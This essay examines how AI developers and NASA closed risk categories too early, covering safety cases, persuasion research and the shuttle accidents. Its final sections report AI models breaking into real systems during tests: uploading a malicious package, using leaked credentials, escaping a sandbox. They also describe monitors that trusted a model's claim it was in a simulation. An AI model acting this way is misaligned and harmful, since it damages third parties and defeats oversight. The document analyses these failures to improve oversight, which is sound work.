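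The table lists some possible defeaters for the earlier browser-agent claim, which set a limit of 1 failure in 30,000 encounters. The percentages are invented. Each is the chance that a defeater is correct and makes the claim false, after the developer has done what it can to address it.

| Defeater | Evidence that could answer it | Remaining chance |
|---|---|---|
| Real attackers are better than the test attacker | Tests by a stronger attacker who has practised on the product | 3% |
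| The agent behaved well because it recognised the test | Harmless instructions planted in the sessions of users who agreed to it | 1% |
| The automatic checker missed successful attacks | People recheck a random sample of clean trials | 0.5% |
| Agents meet more planted instructions than the developer assumed | Counts from real use | 0.5% |
| An attack exists that nobody has thought of | None that would settle it | 2% |

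The probabilities of these doubts add up to 7%, so the chance that at least one is correct is at most 7%. With the costs used earlier, the developer could close the category if it would notice a mistake within about three months, but not if noticing would take six. If a stronger attacker had already succeeded, as Gray Swan's did in the coding tests of Opus 5, the first doubt would be confirmed and the developer would have to withdraw or narrow the claim.

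A developer that wants to close a category has little reason to look hard for defeaters, so its list may be incomplete. Clymer and colleagues cite Charles Haddon-Cave, who analysed the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft. He proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases", so that reviewers would concentrate on what could go wrong. Clymer and colleagues would keep the safety case and have outside experts write a risk case, and reviewers would hear both sides, as in a trial. They suggest borrowing from the advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration, which use outside experts, often let the public take part and hold formal votes.

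They also want regulators to make sure at least as much expert effort goes into the risk case as into the safety case. That would be excessive for a citation lookup, but it seems reasonable for weapons or for agents that can spend their users' money.

### Criteria set beforehand, or judgement afterwards

Even with a careful safety case, someone can still decide what counts as "good enough" after seeing the results. Mowshowitz (2026) accused Anthropic of doing roughly this when it assessed its November models, writing in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the company gathers a lot of data "and then we vibe".

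Mowshowitz's criticism is clearest for biology, where teams worked on research tasks with Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Opus 5.5. However, no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided the model hadn't reached the company's second biology threshold. Mowshowitz agreed, but he asked what higher number would have counted as reaching it. Without an answer, every new model can look like a small step beyond the last one, and the company may never reach a point where it has to act.

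If the attack success rate falls a little with each release, someone may eventually decide that it looks low enough to close the category. Publishing a maximum acceptable rate beforehand makes this harder.

Developers have good reasons not to rely on numbers alone, because models can saturate a benchmark or detect that they are being tested, and a limit that seemed sensible a year ago can become meaningless. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European rules, combines scores chosen in advance with a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. Mowshowitz himself thinks Anthropic's judgements usually lead to good decisions.

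A reasonable compromise would let reviewers keep a category open if they distrusted the evidence, even when it had met the published limit, but not let them close one that had missed it. Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks already has a similar rule, which lets reviewers raise a score but not lower it.

The institution also has to decide what to do when the evidence is unclear. In August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" critical capabilities in Astra, and it treated that doubt as a reason for caution. It makes sense to do the same with closure and keep the category open when in doubt, provided the institution also sets a date for its next decision. Otherwise, a category could stay open for years just because nobody has looked at it again.

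### Who signs

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs. Top leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. If OpenAI used the same procedure to close a risk category, the people making the final decision would also be responsible for the budget and the release schedule. They may well decide carefully, but outsiders would have trouble telling whether they had.

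*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety rules of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria and found that independent checks were uncommon. The median overall score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. Seven companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. The median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was also zero. All 12 scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate.

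Those scores measure what companies promise in documents, and their practice could be better or worse. Still, many of the gaps look fixable, because a company that copied the best commitment any competitor had made on each criterion would score 54%. The difference between this combined score and the median was largest in governance, at 75% versus 20%.

Outside evaluators can make a company's decision easier to challenge. A few days before Mowshowitz's post in November, the evaluation organisation METR estimated that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. Mowshowitz used the estimate to dispute Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not reached one of its autonomy thresholds. Anthropic still made the decision, but readers no longer had to rely only on its account.

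An outside evaluator assessing a closure would need to see the raw results, including the attacks that the company had classified as permitted, and be free to publish any disagreement. An evaluator that depends on the company for its next contract has a reason to agree with it. A regulator could reduce this pressure by choosing the evaluator, even if the company still pays.

One workable arrangement would require two signatures. The outside evaluator would sign the estimate of $p$ and the list of unanswered doubts, and a named executive would sign the decision to accept them. This follows Jeffrey's distinction between reporting a probability and acting on it, and it prevents the executive from later claiming that the evaluator made the decision.

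OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to recording why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might undermine that reasoning, much like the lapse condition in a written claim. But outside experts contribute only "as available and appropriate", so OpenAI decides whether anyone independent looks at the record.

### How OpenAI dropped persuasion

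OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its list of tracked risks in April 2025 shows how much can depend on the criteria. OpenAI's original framework had tracked it alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological and nuclear threats. The new version tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria:

- there is a plausible way for AI to cause the harm
- tests can measure the relevant ability
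- the harm would be severe
- the harm wasn't possible with the tools of about 2021
- the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy

OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit these criteria but did not say which ones it failed. Severity is a likely candidate, since OpenAI measures it in casualties and dollars, and the harm from a manipulated election is hard to express in those terms. Whether persuasion meets the last criterion is also debatable, because opinions usually change slowly but a country can't easily rerun an election.

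Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company also stopped testing models for persuasion risks before release. They quoted several critics. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics, said the decision ignored the danger to children and to people in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, called it a mistake given how persuasive models were becoming. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies giving a risk lower priority just as their models approached it.

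An AI safety researcher who spoke anonymously thought the change was reasonable. He said persuasion is difficult to evaluate before release and is a vaguer risk than a chemical attack or a cyberattack. OpenAI also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and said it would continue to study how persuasive its models are.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI hadn't even made persuasion a "research category", OpenAI's label for risks that don't meet the criteria but need more work. OpenAI did move nuclear and radiological risks into that category. This objection is probably the strongest criticism, since research categories seem to be meant for risks that are hard to measure.

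Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its framework in September, five months after OpenAI's decision. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* also covers manipulation, although the company calls its approach "exploratory". The framework defines severity levels for the other three risks it lists, but not for manipulation, and says manipulation risks may be best handled by monitoring after release. Whether persuasion is on OpenAI's list therefore depends on which document is meant.

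Two studies from 2026 help show whether the removal was wise. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, researched them in advance and could win cash prizes. The debaters moved people's views by 8.3 percentage points compared with a conversation about something else, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to charity.

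The advantage seems to come from the amount of information AI can deliver. Its replies averaged 294 words and started almost immediately, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching, but real chatbots have no such limits. The study also shows that testers can measure at least one form of persuasive ability.

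A persuasive chatbot still needs people to talk to it about the right topic. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot that 3,160 people used for ordinary tasks. With one group, whenever universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) came up naturally, the chatbot quietly argued against the user's view. Eight weeks of this moved support for a payment of \$1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, which is within the margin of error. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved it by 21 points.

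The hidden arguments had little effect partly because many people never saw them. After five weeks, only a third of the group had had a conversation in which the chatbot mentioned basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to encourage such conversations, but 40% still never had one. This doesn't fully explain why the hidden arguments had less effect than one open conversation. On a scale combining three questions, the hidden arguments had an effect of 0.034 standard deviations. If people who never saw the arguments weren't affected at all, the effect on everyone else was about 0.057, a sixth of the 0.36 from one open conversation.

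These results give OpenAI's decision some support. If secret persuasion has little effect and open persuasion has a lot, it makes sense to look for people who run open campaigns, which is what usage rules and misuse investigations are for. But the experiment tested only one issue over eight weeks, and a political campaign or a scammer can start conversations on any topic. Both studies appeared more than a year after the removal, so they couldn't have justified it at the time.

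The closure rule suggests that OpenAI should have wanted strong evidence before closing the persuasion category. Stopping one set of tests before each release probably saves little, and a mistake could go unnoticed for a long time. Velez and colleagues needed a randomised experiment with thousands of people to detect the effect of the hidden arguments, and their weekly surveys during the experiment did not detect it. A company that only looks for accounts breaking its rules would be unlikely to notice such a small effect. Moving persuasion to the research list, as OpenAI did with nuclear risks, would have taken little effort and kept the question open.

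## How categories get closed too early

OpenAI at least announced that it was dropping persuasion as a risk category and gave a reason. In January 1986, NASA's records listed a dangerous fault in the space shuttle as closed. Five days later, the fault destroyed Challenger and killed its crew of seven. The managers responsible for the part later said they had never agreed to close the issue. In 2003, NASA lost Columbia and its crew of seven to a problem it had closed repeatedly over 20 years. In both cases, NASA seems to have closed the problem prematurely, meaning that the evidence available at the time did not justify closing it. Official inquiries published the paperwork for both.

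### Challenger: closed on the strength of a plan

Each joint between the segments of the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters had a rubber O-ring to seal in hot gas and a second ring as a backup. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) traced doubts about this design to a 1977 test in which the joint opened under pressure. The contractor, Morton Thiokol, had calculated that it would close. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, reported that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". In December 1982 Marshall accepted that the backup ring might not work once the joint had opened, and NASA then waived its own rule requiring a backup.

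Some of the rings came back from flights partly burned. In early 1984 engineers calculated that hot gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test showed that a ring could lose 0.095 inches and still seal. That left a margin of about 5%. After a flight in April 1985, inspectors found a ring that had lost 0.171 inches and had never sealed. The backup ring had held, but it was damaged too. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a "launch constraint", which was supposed to block launches until engineers had fixed the problem or shown that it wouldn't recur on the next flight, but he then waived it for six flights in a row.

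Thiokol was still looking for a fix that December. Its engineer Brian Russell recalled that Marshall's director of engineering asked then for problems open for six months or more to be closed. Russell wrote a memo giving 17 reasons to close this one, including tests Thiokol had not yet run. His colleague Al McDonald sent NASA the request to close it, noting that the problem would not be fully resolved for some time. When the commission asked Russell why he would close a problem he was still trying to fix, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it."

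On 23 January 1986, staff at Marshall recorded in the tracking system that the problem was "considered closed". A lawyer read out the entry at the Presidential Commission's last hearing. The entry cited Thiokol's plan for improving the seals and its letter asking for closure, neither of which reported a repair. Mulloy testified that he had rejected the request because the problem wasn't resolved, and that the people who ran the tracking system had made the entry by mistake.

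Before each launch, a quality representative checked that managers had discussed every problem on the list of open problems, and the mistake took the O-rings off that list. I doubt this changed the outcome, since Mulloy had waived the constraint six times while the item was open and would probably have done so again. NASA had stopped treating the erosion as a reason not to fly long before anyone recorded the problem as closed.

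The evidence on file also included a pattern that nobody had looked for. On the night before the launch, engineers warned that cold weather would stiffen the rings. Managers compared the temperatures of the flights on which rings had been damaged, which ranged from 53°F to 75°F, and saw no trend. They left out the flights without damage. With those included, the Presidential Commission found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven damaged ones is

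$$\binom{7}{4} \Big/ \binom{24}{4} = \frac{35}{10{,}626} \approx 0.3\%$$

The true figure is somewhat higher because the commission chose the dividing line after seeing the data. Still, a calculation that takes a few minutes gives strong evidence. The joints were at about 31°F when Challenger launched.

### Columbia: from anomaly to maintenance

Pieces of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle's external fuel tank during launch and hit the shuttle. NASA's original requirements prohibited this, because even a thumbnail could mark the tiles that protected the shuttle from the heat of re-entry. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), photographs showed foam coming off on 65 of the 79 missions that had usable pictures.

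NASA normally recorded a serious loss of foam as an "in-flight anomaly". Before the next launch, someone had to resolve it or prove that it didn't threaten the shuttle or its crew. Over time, NASA closed these anomalies on weaker grounds.

| Flight | What happened | How NASA dealt with it |
|---|---|---|
| STS-7, 1983 | A 19-by-12-inch piece came off the bipod ramp, a block of foam where the shuttle joins the tank | Closed because technicians had repaired the shuttle's tiles |
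| STS-32R, 1990 | Foam came off the ramp and the area around it | Closed on the theory that trapped gas was to blame; engineers made small vent holes |
| STS-50, 1992 | A 26-by-10-inch piece came off the ramp and a tile suffered record damage | One office called it an "accepted flight risk", another said it was not a safety issue |
| STS-56 and STS-58, 1993 | Foam came off other parts of the tank | Closed as "in-family", meaning within past experience |
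| STS-87, 1997 | Debris hit the shuttle 308 times | Closed as an accepted risk after years of attempted fixes had failed |
| STS-112, October 2002 | A 4-by-5-by-12-inch piece came off the ramp and damaged a booster | Never recorded as an anomaly |

NASA's definition of "accepted risk" required engineers to fully understand a threat and consider it unlikely to happen again. Foam came off the shuttle on most flights, and Spaceflight Now's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Findings* reports that NASA did not fully understand why, even after the accident. A reviewer could have rejected the "accepted risk" label for foam loss by checking it against the definition, without technical knowledge of foam.

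After STS-112, NASA's photographic analysts recommended recording an anomaly, as was usual. A board chaired by the shuttle programme manager, Ron Dittemore, instead gave the fuel tank office an "action" to find the cause and propose a fix. The answer was due on 5 December, after the next shuttle's planned launch on 10 November. The deadline later slipped until after Columbia's flight as well. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought pressure to finish part of the International Space Station on time had influenced the decision.

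At the readiness review for the next flight, the manager of the fuel tank office presented slides to argue that it was safe to fly because foam had never caused dangerous damage in 112 flights, including three on which the bipod ramp was known to have lost foam. Only those three flights were evidence of what happens when the ramp loses foam. Three is too small a sample for the rule of three, but the exact calculation behind that rule gives a 95% upper limit of $1 - 0.05^{1/3}$, or 63%, on the chance of dangerous damage when the ramp loses foam. Investigators later found that the ramp had lost foam on six flights before Columbia's last one, but even six safe landings would leave a limit of 39%.

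NASA's safety office also estimated a 99% chance that the ramp would not lose foam on the next flight. It used only the 61 flights since the last loss it knew about, and treated the right-hand ramp as equally likely to lose foam, though no one had seen it do so. The investigators counted seven losses from the left ramp, including Columbia's, in the 72 flights with good enough pictures, or about 10%. The slides also falsely said that the ramp's design had not changed.

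The managers at the review agreed to call the foam an accepted risk. Because the loss on STS-112 was classed only as an "action", the rules didn't require anyone to discuss it before Columbia's launch on 16 January 2003, and the documents for Columbia's pre-launch review don't mention it. Foam from the ramp then struck Columbia's left wing. Managers classed the strike as a maintenance matter and declined to have the wing photographed in orbit. In 1988, after debris hit another shuttle, mission control had asked the crew to inspect the damage straight away. That shuttle had lost a tile and may have survived only because a thick aluminium plate happened to be underneath.

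### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), argued that the launch was a mistake rather than misconduct. She attributed it to the normalisation of deviance, in which people accept a small departure from the rules because it seems harmless, then judge the next one against it. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary for people working on patient safety, adds that knowledge about the shuttle's seals was scattered among groups that tended to keep it to themselves.

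Vaughan's account displaced "groupthink", in which members of a group put harmony ahead of criticism. Social scientists had mostly blamed groupthink, according to the magazine Astronomy. That explanation fits the O-ring records poorly, since engineers at both Marshall and Thiokol objected in writing for years.

Those objections are also a problem for Vaughan. If engineers kept saying the seals were dangerous, the organisation as a whole had not come to see the erosion as normal. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, summarises the commission's harsher view that managers knew or should have known about the danger and failed to tell senior officials. On that reading, the remedy is to hold managers responsible and make sure warnings reach the top. If Vaughan is right, replacing the managers would achieve little, because their successors would learn the same habits.

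The records partly support both views. Headquarters never heard about the launch constraint through the readiness reviews, which is the sort of failure the commission had in mind. But several managers apparently believed that the backup ring would nearly always work, and Thiokol and Marshall kept describing the seal in their documents as having a backup long after NASA had officially decided that it did not. The Columbia accident seems to support Vaughan's view, since the same pattern returned 17 years later, after an inquiry and with different people in many of the jobs.

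I think the concept's more serious weakness is that it is much easier to apply after an accident than before one. Engineers often discover that something they didn't expect is harmless, and treating every such discovery as deviance would be wasteful. One practical way to tell learning from deviance is to look at how an organisation responds when its prediction fails. Thiokol predicted at most 0.090 inches of erosion and later found 0.171. An organisation that was learning would have concluded that it didn't understand the joint. NASA and Thiokol instead attributed the result to a faulty leak check on that joint, changed the check and kept flying.

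AI developers could make the same mistake if they raise a limit after a model exceeds it. Suppose a company decides that at most 1% of attacks may succeed, measures 1.4%, finds no reported harm and raises the limit to 2%. The absence of reported harm is a weak reason for the new limit, though the limit may still be reasonable.

### Stopping at the first diagnosis that fits

In medicine, "premature closure" means that a doctor stops considering other diagnoses once one seems to fit. For example, a patient arrives with chest pain and a history of heartburn. The doctor diagnoses heartburn, the patient feels a little better after an antacid, and nobody checks for a heart attack, even though all of these facts would also fit one.

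*Diagnostic Error in Internal Medicine* (Graber, Franklin and Gordon, 2005) reviewed 100 diagnostic errors and found that the most common mistake in doctors' thinking was premature closure, which means stopping at the first plausible diagnosis. Doctors also do this in many cases that turn out fine, but the study covered only cases that had gone wrong, so it doesn't show how risky the habit is. The shuttle inquiries have the same limitation, because nobody investigates the problems that NASA closed correctly.

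The foam loss on STS-32R is an example of this kind of error. Engineers had a plausible explanation (trapped gas) and a cheap fix (vent holes). Investigators' later experiments suggested that other mechanisms might be at work. NASA could have learned this much earlier by asking what else would make foam come off and by treating the next loss as evidence against the diagnosis.

Checklists of alternative diagnoses are a popular remedy, but trials of them have had mixed results. A confident doctor has little reason to consult one, and doctors who do use one can still miss a diagnosis that isn't on it. NASA used a checklist of open problems before Challenger's launch, but it failed because the O-ring problem had been removed from the list. AI risk reviewers should therefore work from an old list of risks as well as the current one, and find out what happened to every item that has disappeared.

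### Five ways for an argument to end

An institution can stop arguing about a risk without learning anything new about it. In *Ethical theory and the problem of closure*, a chapter in Engelhardt and Caplan's *Scientific controversies*, Beauchamp (1987) points out that "closure" can mean either resolving a controversy or ending it without resolving it. He distinguishes five senses, which correspond roughly to the rows below. The examples in the rows are invented.

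| How the argument ends | Example in an AI company |
|---|---|
| Sound argument | Reviewers confirm that an agent has no tool that could send data out |
| Consensus | Everyone on the safety team now thinks the risk is low |
| Procedure | A committee votes to close the category |
| Negotiation | The safety team drops its objection in return for more staff |
| Loss of interest | People stop raising the subject at meetings |

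To see which of these says anything about the risk, a reviewer can ask whether the argument would have ended in the same way if the danger were still there. In terms of probability, an event $E$ is evidence that a risk is under control only if

$$\frac{P(E \mid \text{controlled})}{P(E \mid \text{not controlled})} > 1$$

A safety team that needs staff might agree to close a risk category in exchange for them whether or not the risk is solved, so the agreement is little evidence that it is. The same is true when people close a category because they are bored with it. A sound argument is better evidence because it depends on facts about the system. For example, if the argument is that an agent has no tool that could send data out, a competent check would probably find such a tool if there were one.

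Consensus and procedure are less clear-cut grounds for closing a category. Agreement among experts can be good evidence if each of them examined the data separately, but its value then comes from the data and the arguments. The managers who agreed that the foam was an accepted risk had all seen the same misleading slides, so their views shouldn't be counted as independent opinions. An institution also needs a procedure for deciding, and two signatures are better than none, but votes and signatures add no evidence beyond what the people giving them checked.

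People can also disagree about how a dispute ended. Martin discusses the dispute over the chemist Linus Pauling's claim that large doses of vitamin C help cancer patients. On the conventional account, two randomised trials at the Mayo Clinic refuted him. On another account, the trials did not test his specific claim, and the medical establishment ended the dispute by denying him a platform and blocking further trials.

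Both accounts could be partly right. The trials are evidence about vitamin C regardless of how their designers felt about Pauling, but a refusal to fund more trials is not. To find out whether vitamin C works, someone should read the trials and check whether the doses and patients matched the claim. Likewise, someone reviewing an AI company's decision to close a risk category should set aside how the internal argument ended and look at which tests the company ran and which systems it tested.

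### Warning signs in an AI case

Shuttle managers didn't hide most of this evidence. Much of it was in documents they had written or signed, so a reviewer with access to the files could have spotted the problem. Four signs seem especially worth looking for when an AI company closes a category.

**The definition has become narrower.** NASA first prohibited foam loss, then asked only whether it was within past experience. The legal tools advertised as hallucination-free may have relied on a similarly narrow definition. A narrower definition can be an improvement, for example when a company claims only that the cases its tool cites exist. The reviewer should ask the company to apply the old definition to the new results. If 60 in 1,000 answers contain an error under the old definition and 8 do under the new one, the company should publish both figures and say who is now responsible for the 52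 answers no longer counted.

One warning sign is that a company has dropped a test without replacing it with a harder one. Anthropic avoided this when it replaced a saturated prompt injection benchmark with a harder one. OpenAI's decision to stop testing models for persuasion before release looks worse, because its substitutes work only after release. A reviewer should also check whether a company closed a category while its most informative test was still running. NASA, for example, approved two flights before its engineers were due to report on the foam.

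**People treat a lack of reports as a lack of failures.** NASA missed two losses of foam from the space shuttle's bipod ramp until investigators asked it to review its pictures. Suppose an AI company's monitoring detects 5% of successful prompt injections and has detected none this year. If there had been $n$ of them, the chance of detecting none would be $0.95^n$, which stays above 5% until $n$ reaches 59. At that 5% threshold, the company can't rule out 58 successful injections. If its monitoring detected half of successful injections, the company could rule out more than four.

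Anthropic's September claim to have found no evidence of a critical jailbreak depends partly on this detection rate, because anyone who wanted to use one had good reason to keep it secret. A company can estimate this rate by having testers run a known number of harmless attacks without telling the monitoring team, then counting how many the team notices.

**A company breaks up the team working on a risk before anyone else can do the team's job.** In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people within four years. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders had resigned. It said it was integrating the work more deeply into its other research. Jan Leike, one of those leaders, wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to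 shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power.

OpenAI never claimed to have solved the problem, so it didn't formally close the category. Its explanation is also plausible in principle, because safety researchers may have more influence working alongside the people building a model than in a separate group. But outsiders can't tell from an announcement whether the work has been integrated or abandoned. OpenAI put co-founder John Schulman in charge of the alignment work, and he left for Anthropic three months later. Outsiders had trouble settling the 2026 dispute over whether OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team for the same reason.

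A reviewer can ask who now owns each task the old team performed, how much time they spend on it, and when they last produced a result. If the company wants to close a category, the reviewer should also ask to see the monitoring working before the researchers leave. A company that can show only a plan for monitoring is in much the same position as Marshall was when its tracking system listed the O-ring problem as closed because there was a plan to fix it.

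None of these signs proves that a closure is wrong. A company may narrow a definition, retire a test and reorganise a team in the same year for good reasons. But when several signs appear together, the burden of proof should shift to the company, especially if it is trying to meet a launch date. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003) found that NASA's safety staff had often accepted critical risks without any supporting analysis, so an internal safety team's sign-off shouldn't be enough to meet that burden.

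## Monitoring a closed category and reopening it

A justified closure can stop holding within a year, because products, users and attackers keep changing. Safeguards also break, and an institution may not notice right away. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), one of Anthropic's classifiers had a gap that the company failed to notice for eleven months. The gap concerned chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic gave that category a worse rating after learning of it.

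A routine check can catch some gaps of this kind much sooner. Suppose a configuration mistake lets some requests skip a classifier. Each day, the developer could test every route into the product with a harmless request that should trigger the classifier. If one of these requests got an ordinary answer, the developer would know about the gap within a day.

### What has to stay in place

Someone has to own the category after closure, with a budget for the safeguard and the authority to reopen it. If the owner needs a product manager's permission to reopen the category, that permission will be hardest to get just before a launch, when reopening matters most.

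The owner should test the complete product regularly, with the same settings that customers use, and add new attacks from time to time.

Routine tests miss some incidents, so people outside the team need a way to report them. In September Anthropic wrote that external evaluators had caught recent cases that its own alignment evaluations had missed. In one, a partner saw Claude Fable 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox and read files outside it. The partner then checked the older Fable 5 and found that it had used the same exploit. Checking older models is worth making routine, because a newly discovered failure has often happened before.

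A closure also needs a date on which it lapses unless someone renews it. Anthropic released at least four models between 24 July 2026 and 9 November 2026, the date it published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). At that pace, new models would trigger a review long before an annual expiry date. The date matters more for a product that stays the same for a year while attackers improve.

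Finally, the institution should write down its reopening triggers, the events or measurements that return a closed category to research. Here is a sample set for prompt injection:

| Trigger | What the owner does at once | When the category goes back to research |
|---|---|---|
| The developer adds or replaces a model, including a fallback model | Tests the complete product before release | The new rate exceeds the limit |
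| The agent gets a new tool or permission | Traces every route by which outside text could reach it | The original argument for closure doesn't cover one of the routes |
| An attack causes serious harm | Switches off the affected feature and searches old records for similar cases | The safeguard worked as designed and still let the attack through |
| A routine test finds too many failures | Repeats the test with a larger sample | The second result also exceeds the limit |
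| Someone discovers a new class of attack | Tries it on every product the closure covers | It beats any of them |

A serious incident doesn't always require research. If an engineer switched off a filter by mistake, the maintenance team can switch it back on and add an alarm. But if an attack got past the filter while it was running, the team may not know how to stop the next one.

Changes to default settings belong in the second row. By September, Anthropic had made Auto Mode the default in Claude Code, which presumably increased the number of sessions that depend on its classifier. A decision to close the category based on earlier use would need to be reviewed, even though the software was the same.

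The number of failures that sets off an alarm takes some arithmetic. Suppose the limit is 1 in 30,000 and the owner runs 30,000 independent trials a month. A system five times safer than the limit would still fail about 0.2 times a month. If a single failure reopened the category, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be

$$1 - e^{-12 \times 0.2} \approx 91\%$$

People would soon learn to ignore such an alarm. If the alarm required four failures in a month, the chance of a false alarm would drop below 0.1% a year. The test would still catch a rate ten times the limit in the first month 99% of the time, but it would take nearly three months on average to catch a rate three times the limit. With an alarm at two failures, the test would catch a rate three times the limit in the first month 80% of the time, but the chance of a false alarm would be 19% a year. Since a mistaken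 closure does more damage the longer it goes unnoticed, the lower threshold makes sense for severe harms.

### How "very low" became "low"

Anthropic's handling of alignment risk in 2026 is the best public example of an AI developer revising a reassuring judgement, although nobody had closed that category. Alignment risk is the danger that a model's own harmful tendencies lead to a catastrophe. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low, though higher than for earlier models. In June, Anthropic corrected the summary of its Mythos 5 system card, which had mistakenly given the risk as "low" instead of "very low". On 24 July, Anthropic again rated the risk "very low" in the Opus 5 card.

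Six days later, the company disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. On 14 August it raised the rating to "low", as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The September system card repeated the new rating. Anthropic kept it for Mythos 5.2 in November, and Mowshowitz tentatively agreed with that rating.

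In the tests, an outside company had asked each model to find a hidden piece of data on a simulated network. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. An internal research model broke into other people's accounts, then stopped when it identified the accounts as real.

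Anthropic said it raised the rating because it had become less certain, even though it thought its arguments probably still supported a lower one. This is a reasonable response to a surprise, because the case for "very low" in the August Risk Report rests partly on Anthropic's alignment tests, which had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

Even one missed problem can say a lot about the tests. Suppose good tests would miss a serious problem 10% of the time and poor ones 50% of the time, and that Anthropic had thought there was a 20% chance that its tests were poor. After one miss, that chance rises to

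$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.5}{0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.1} \approx 56\%$$

The numbers are invented, but the example shows why an incident with limited damage can justify a worse rating: the incident casts doubt on every clean result from the same tests.

Anthropic appears to have made this change by judgement, without a trigger fixed in advance. It acted quickly, about two weeks after disclosure. A written trigger would have made it harder to do nothing and let outsiders know what could bring the rating back down. An earlier outside review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, found that the company's February report did not adequately support a similar rating, "very low", for the risk from AI that automates research.

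Anthropic also had to revise its explanation of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, because the models had written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. After a more thorough assessment, it also attributed the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer evidence that the systems were real, the model kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on the model's own account.

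A wrong diagnosis could have led to the wrong repair. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) set out changes to both the company's security and its alignment work. Closing the open internet connection would have been enough if that had been the only problem.

### Searching 481 million transcripts

Anthropic found the first three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of its models in cybersecurity tests where it believed they could have reached the internet. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, its staff discovered that they had missed a set of tests that also had internet access. The transcripts of those tests contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

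Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

The first search failed because Anthropic chose which records to search based on where it thought the problem could occur, and the incidents happened because someone was wrong about which tests had internet access. The second search is much more convincing because it used evidence in the transcripts themselves. Anyone investigating an incident in a closed category should do the same, because a search based on the assumptions behind the closure can miss the cases that would disprove them.

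Finding all four known incidents again is encouraging, but four is a small sample. If a search detects each severe incident with probability $s$, it will detect all four with probability $s^4$. This is above 5% whenever $s$ is above 47%, so the result is compatible with a search that misses half of all severe incidents. Anthropic also knew about the four incidents when it designed the search. Planting a few hundred realistic fake incidents in the records would give a better estimate, just as harmless test attacks do for live monitoring.

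The automated reviewer could also share the weaknesses of the model it reviews. Anthropic tested several monitors on the three main incidents. Its new live monitors caught such behaviour reliably, while the classifiers in Auto Mode would have blocked two of the three. New monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. The big search did find that incident, so its reviewer evidently didn't make the same mistake. Still, a monitor should judge what a model did before it reads the model's explanation.

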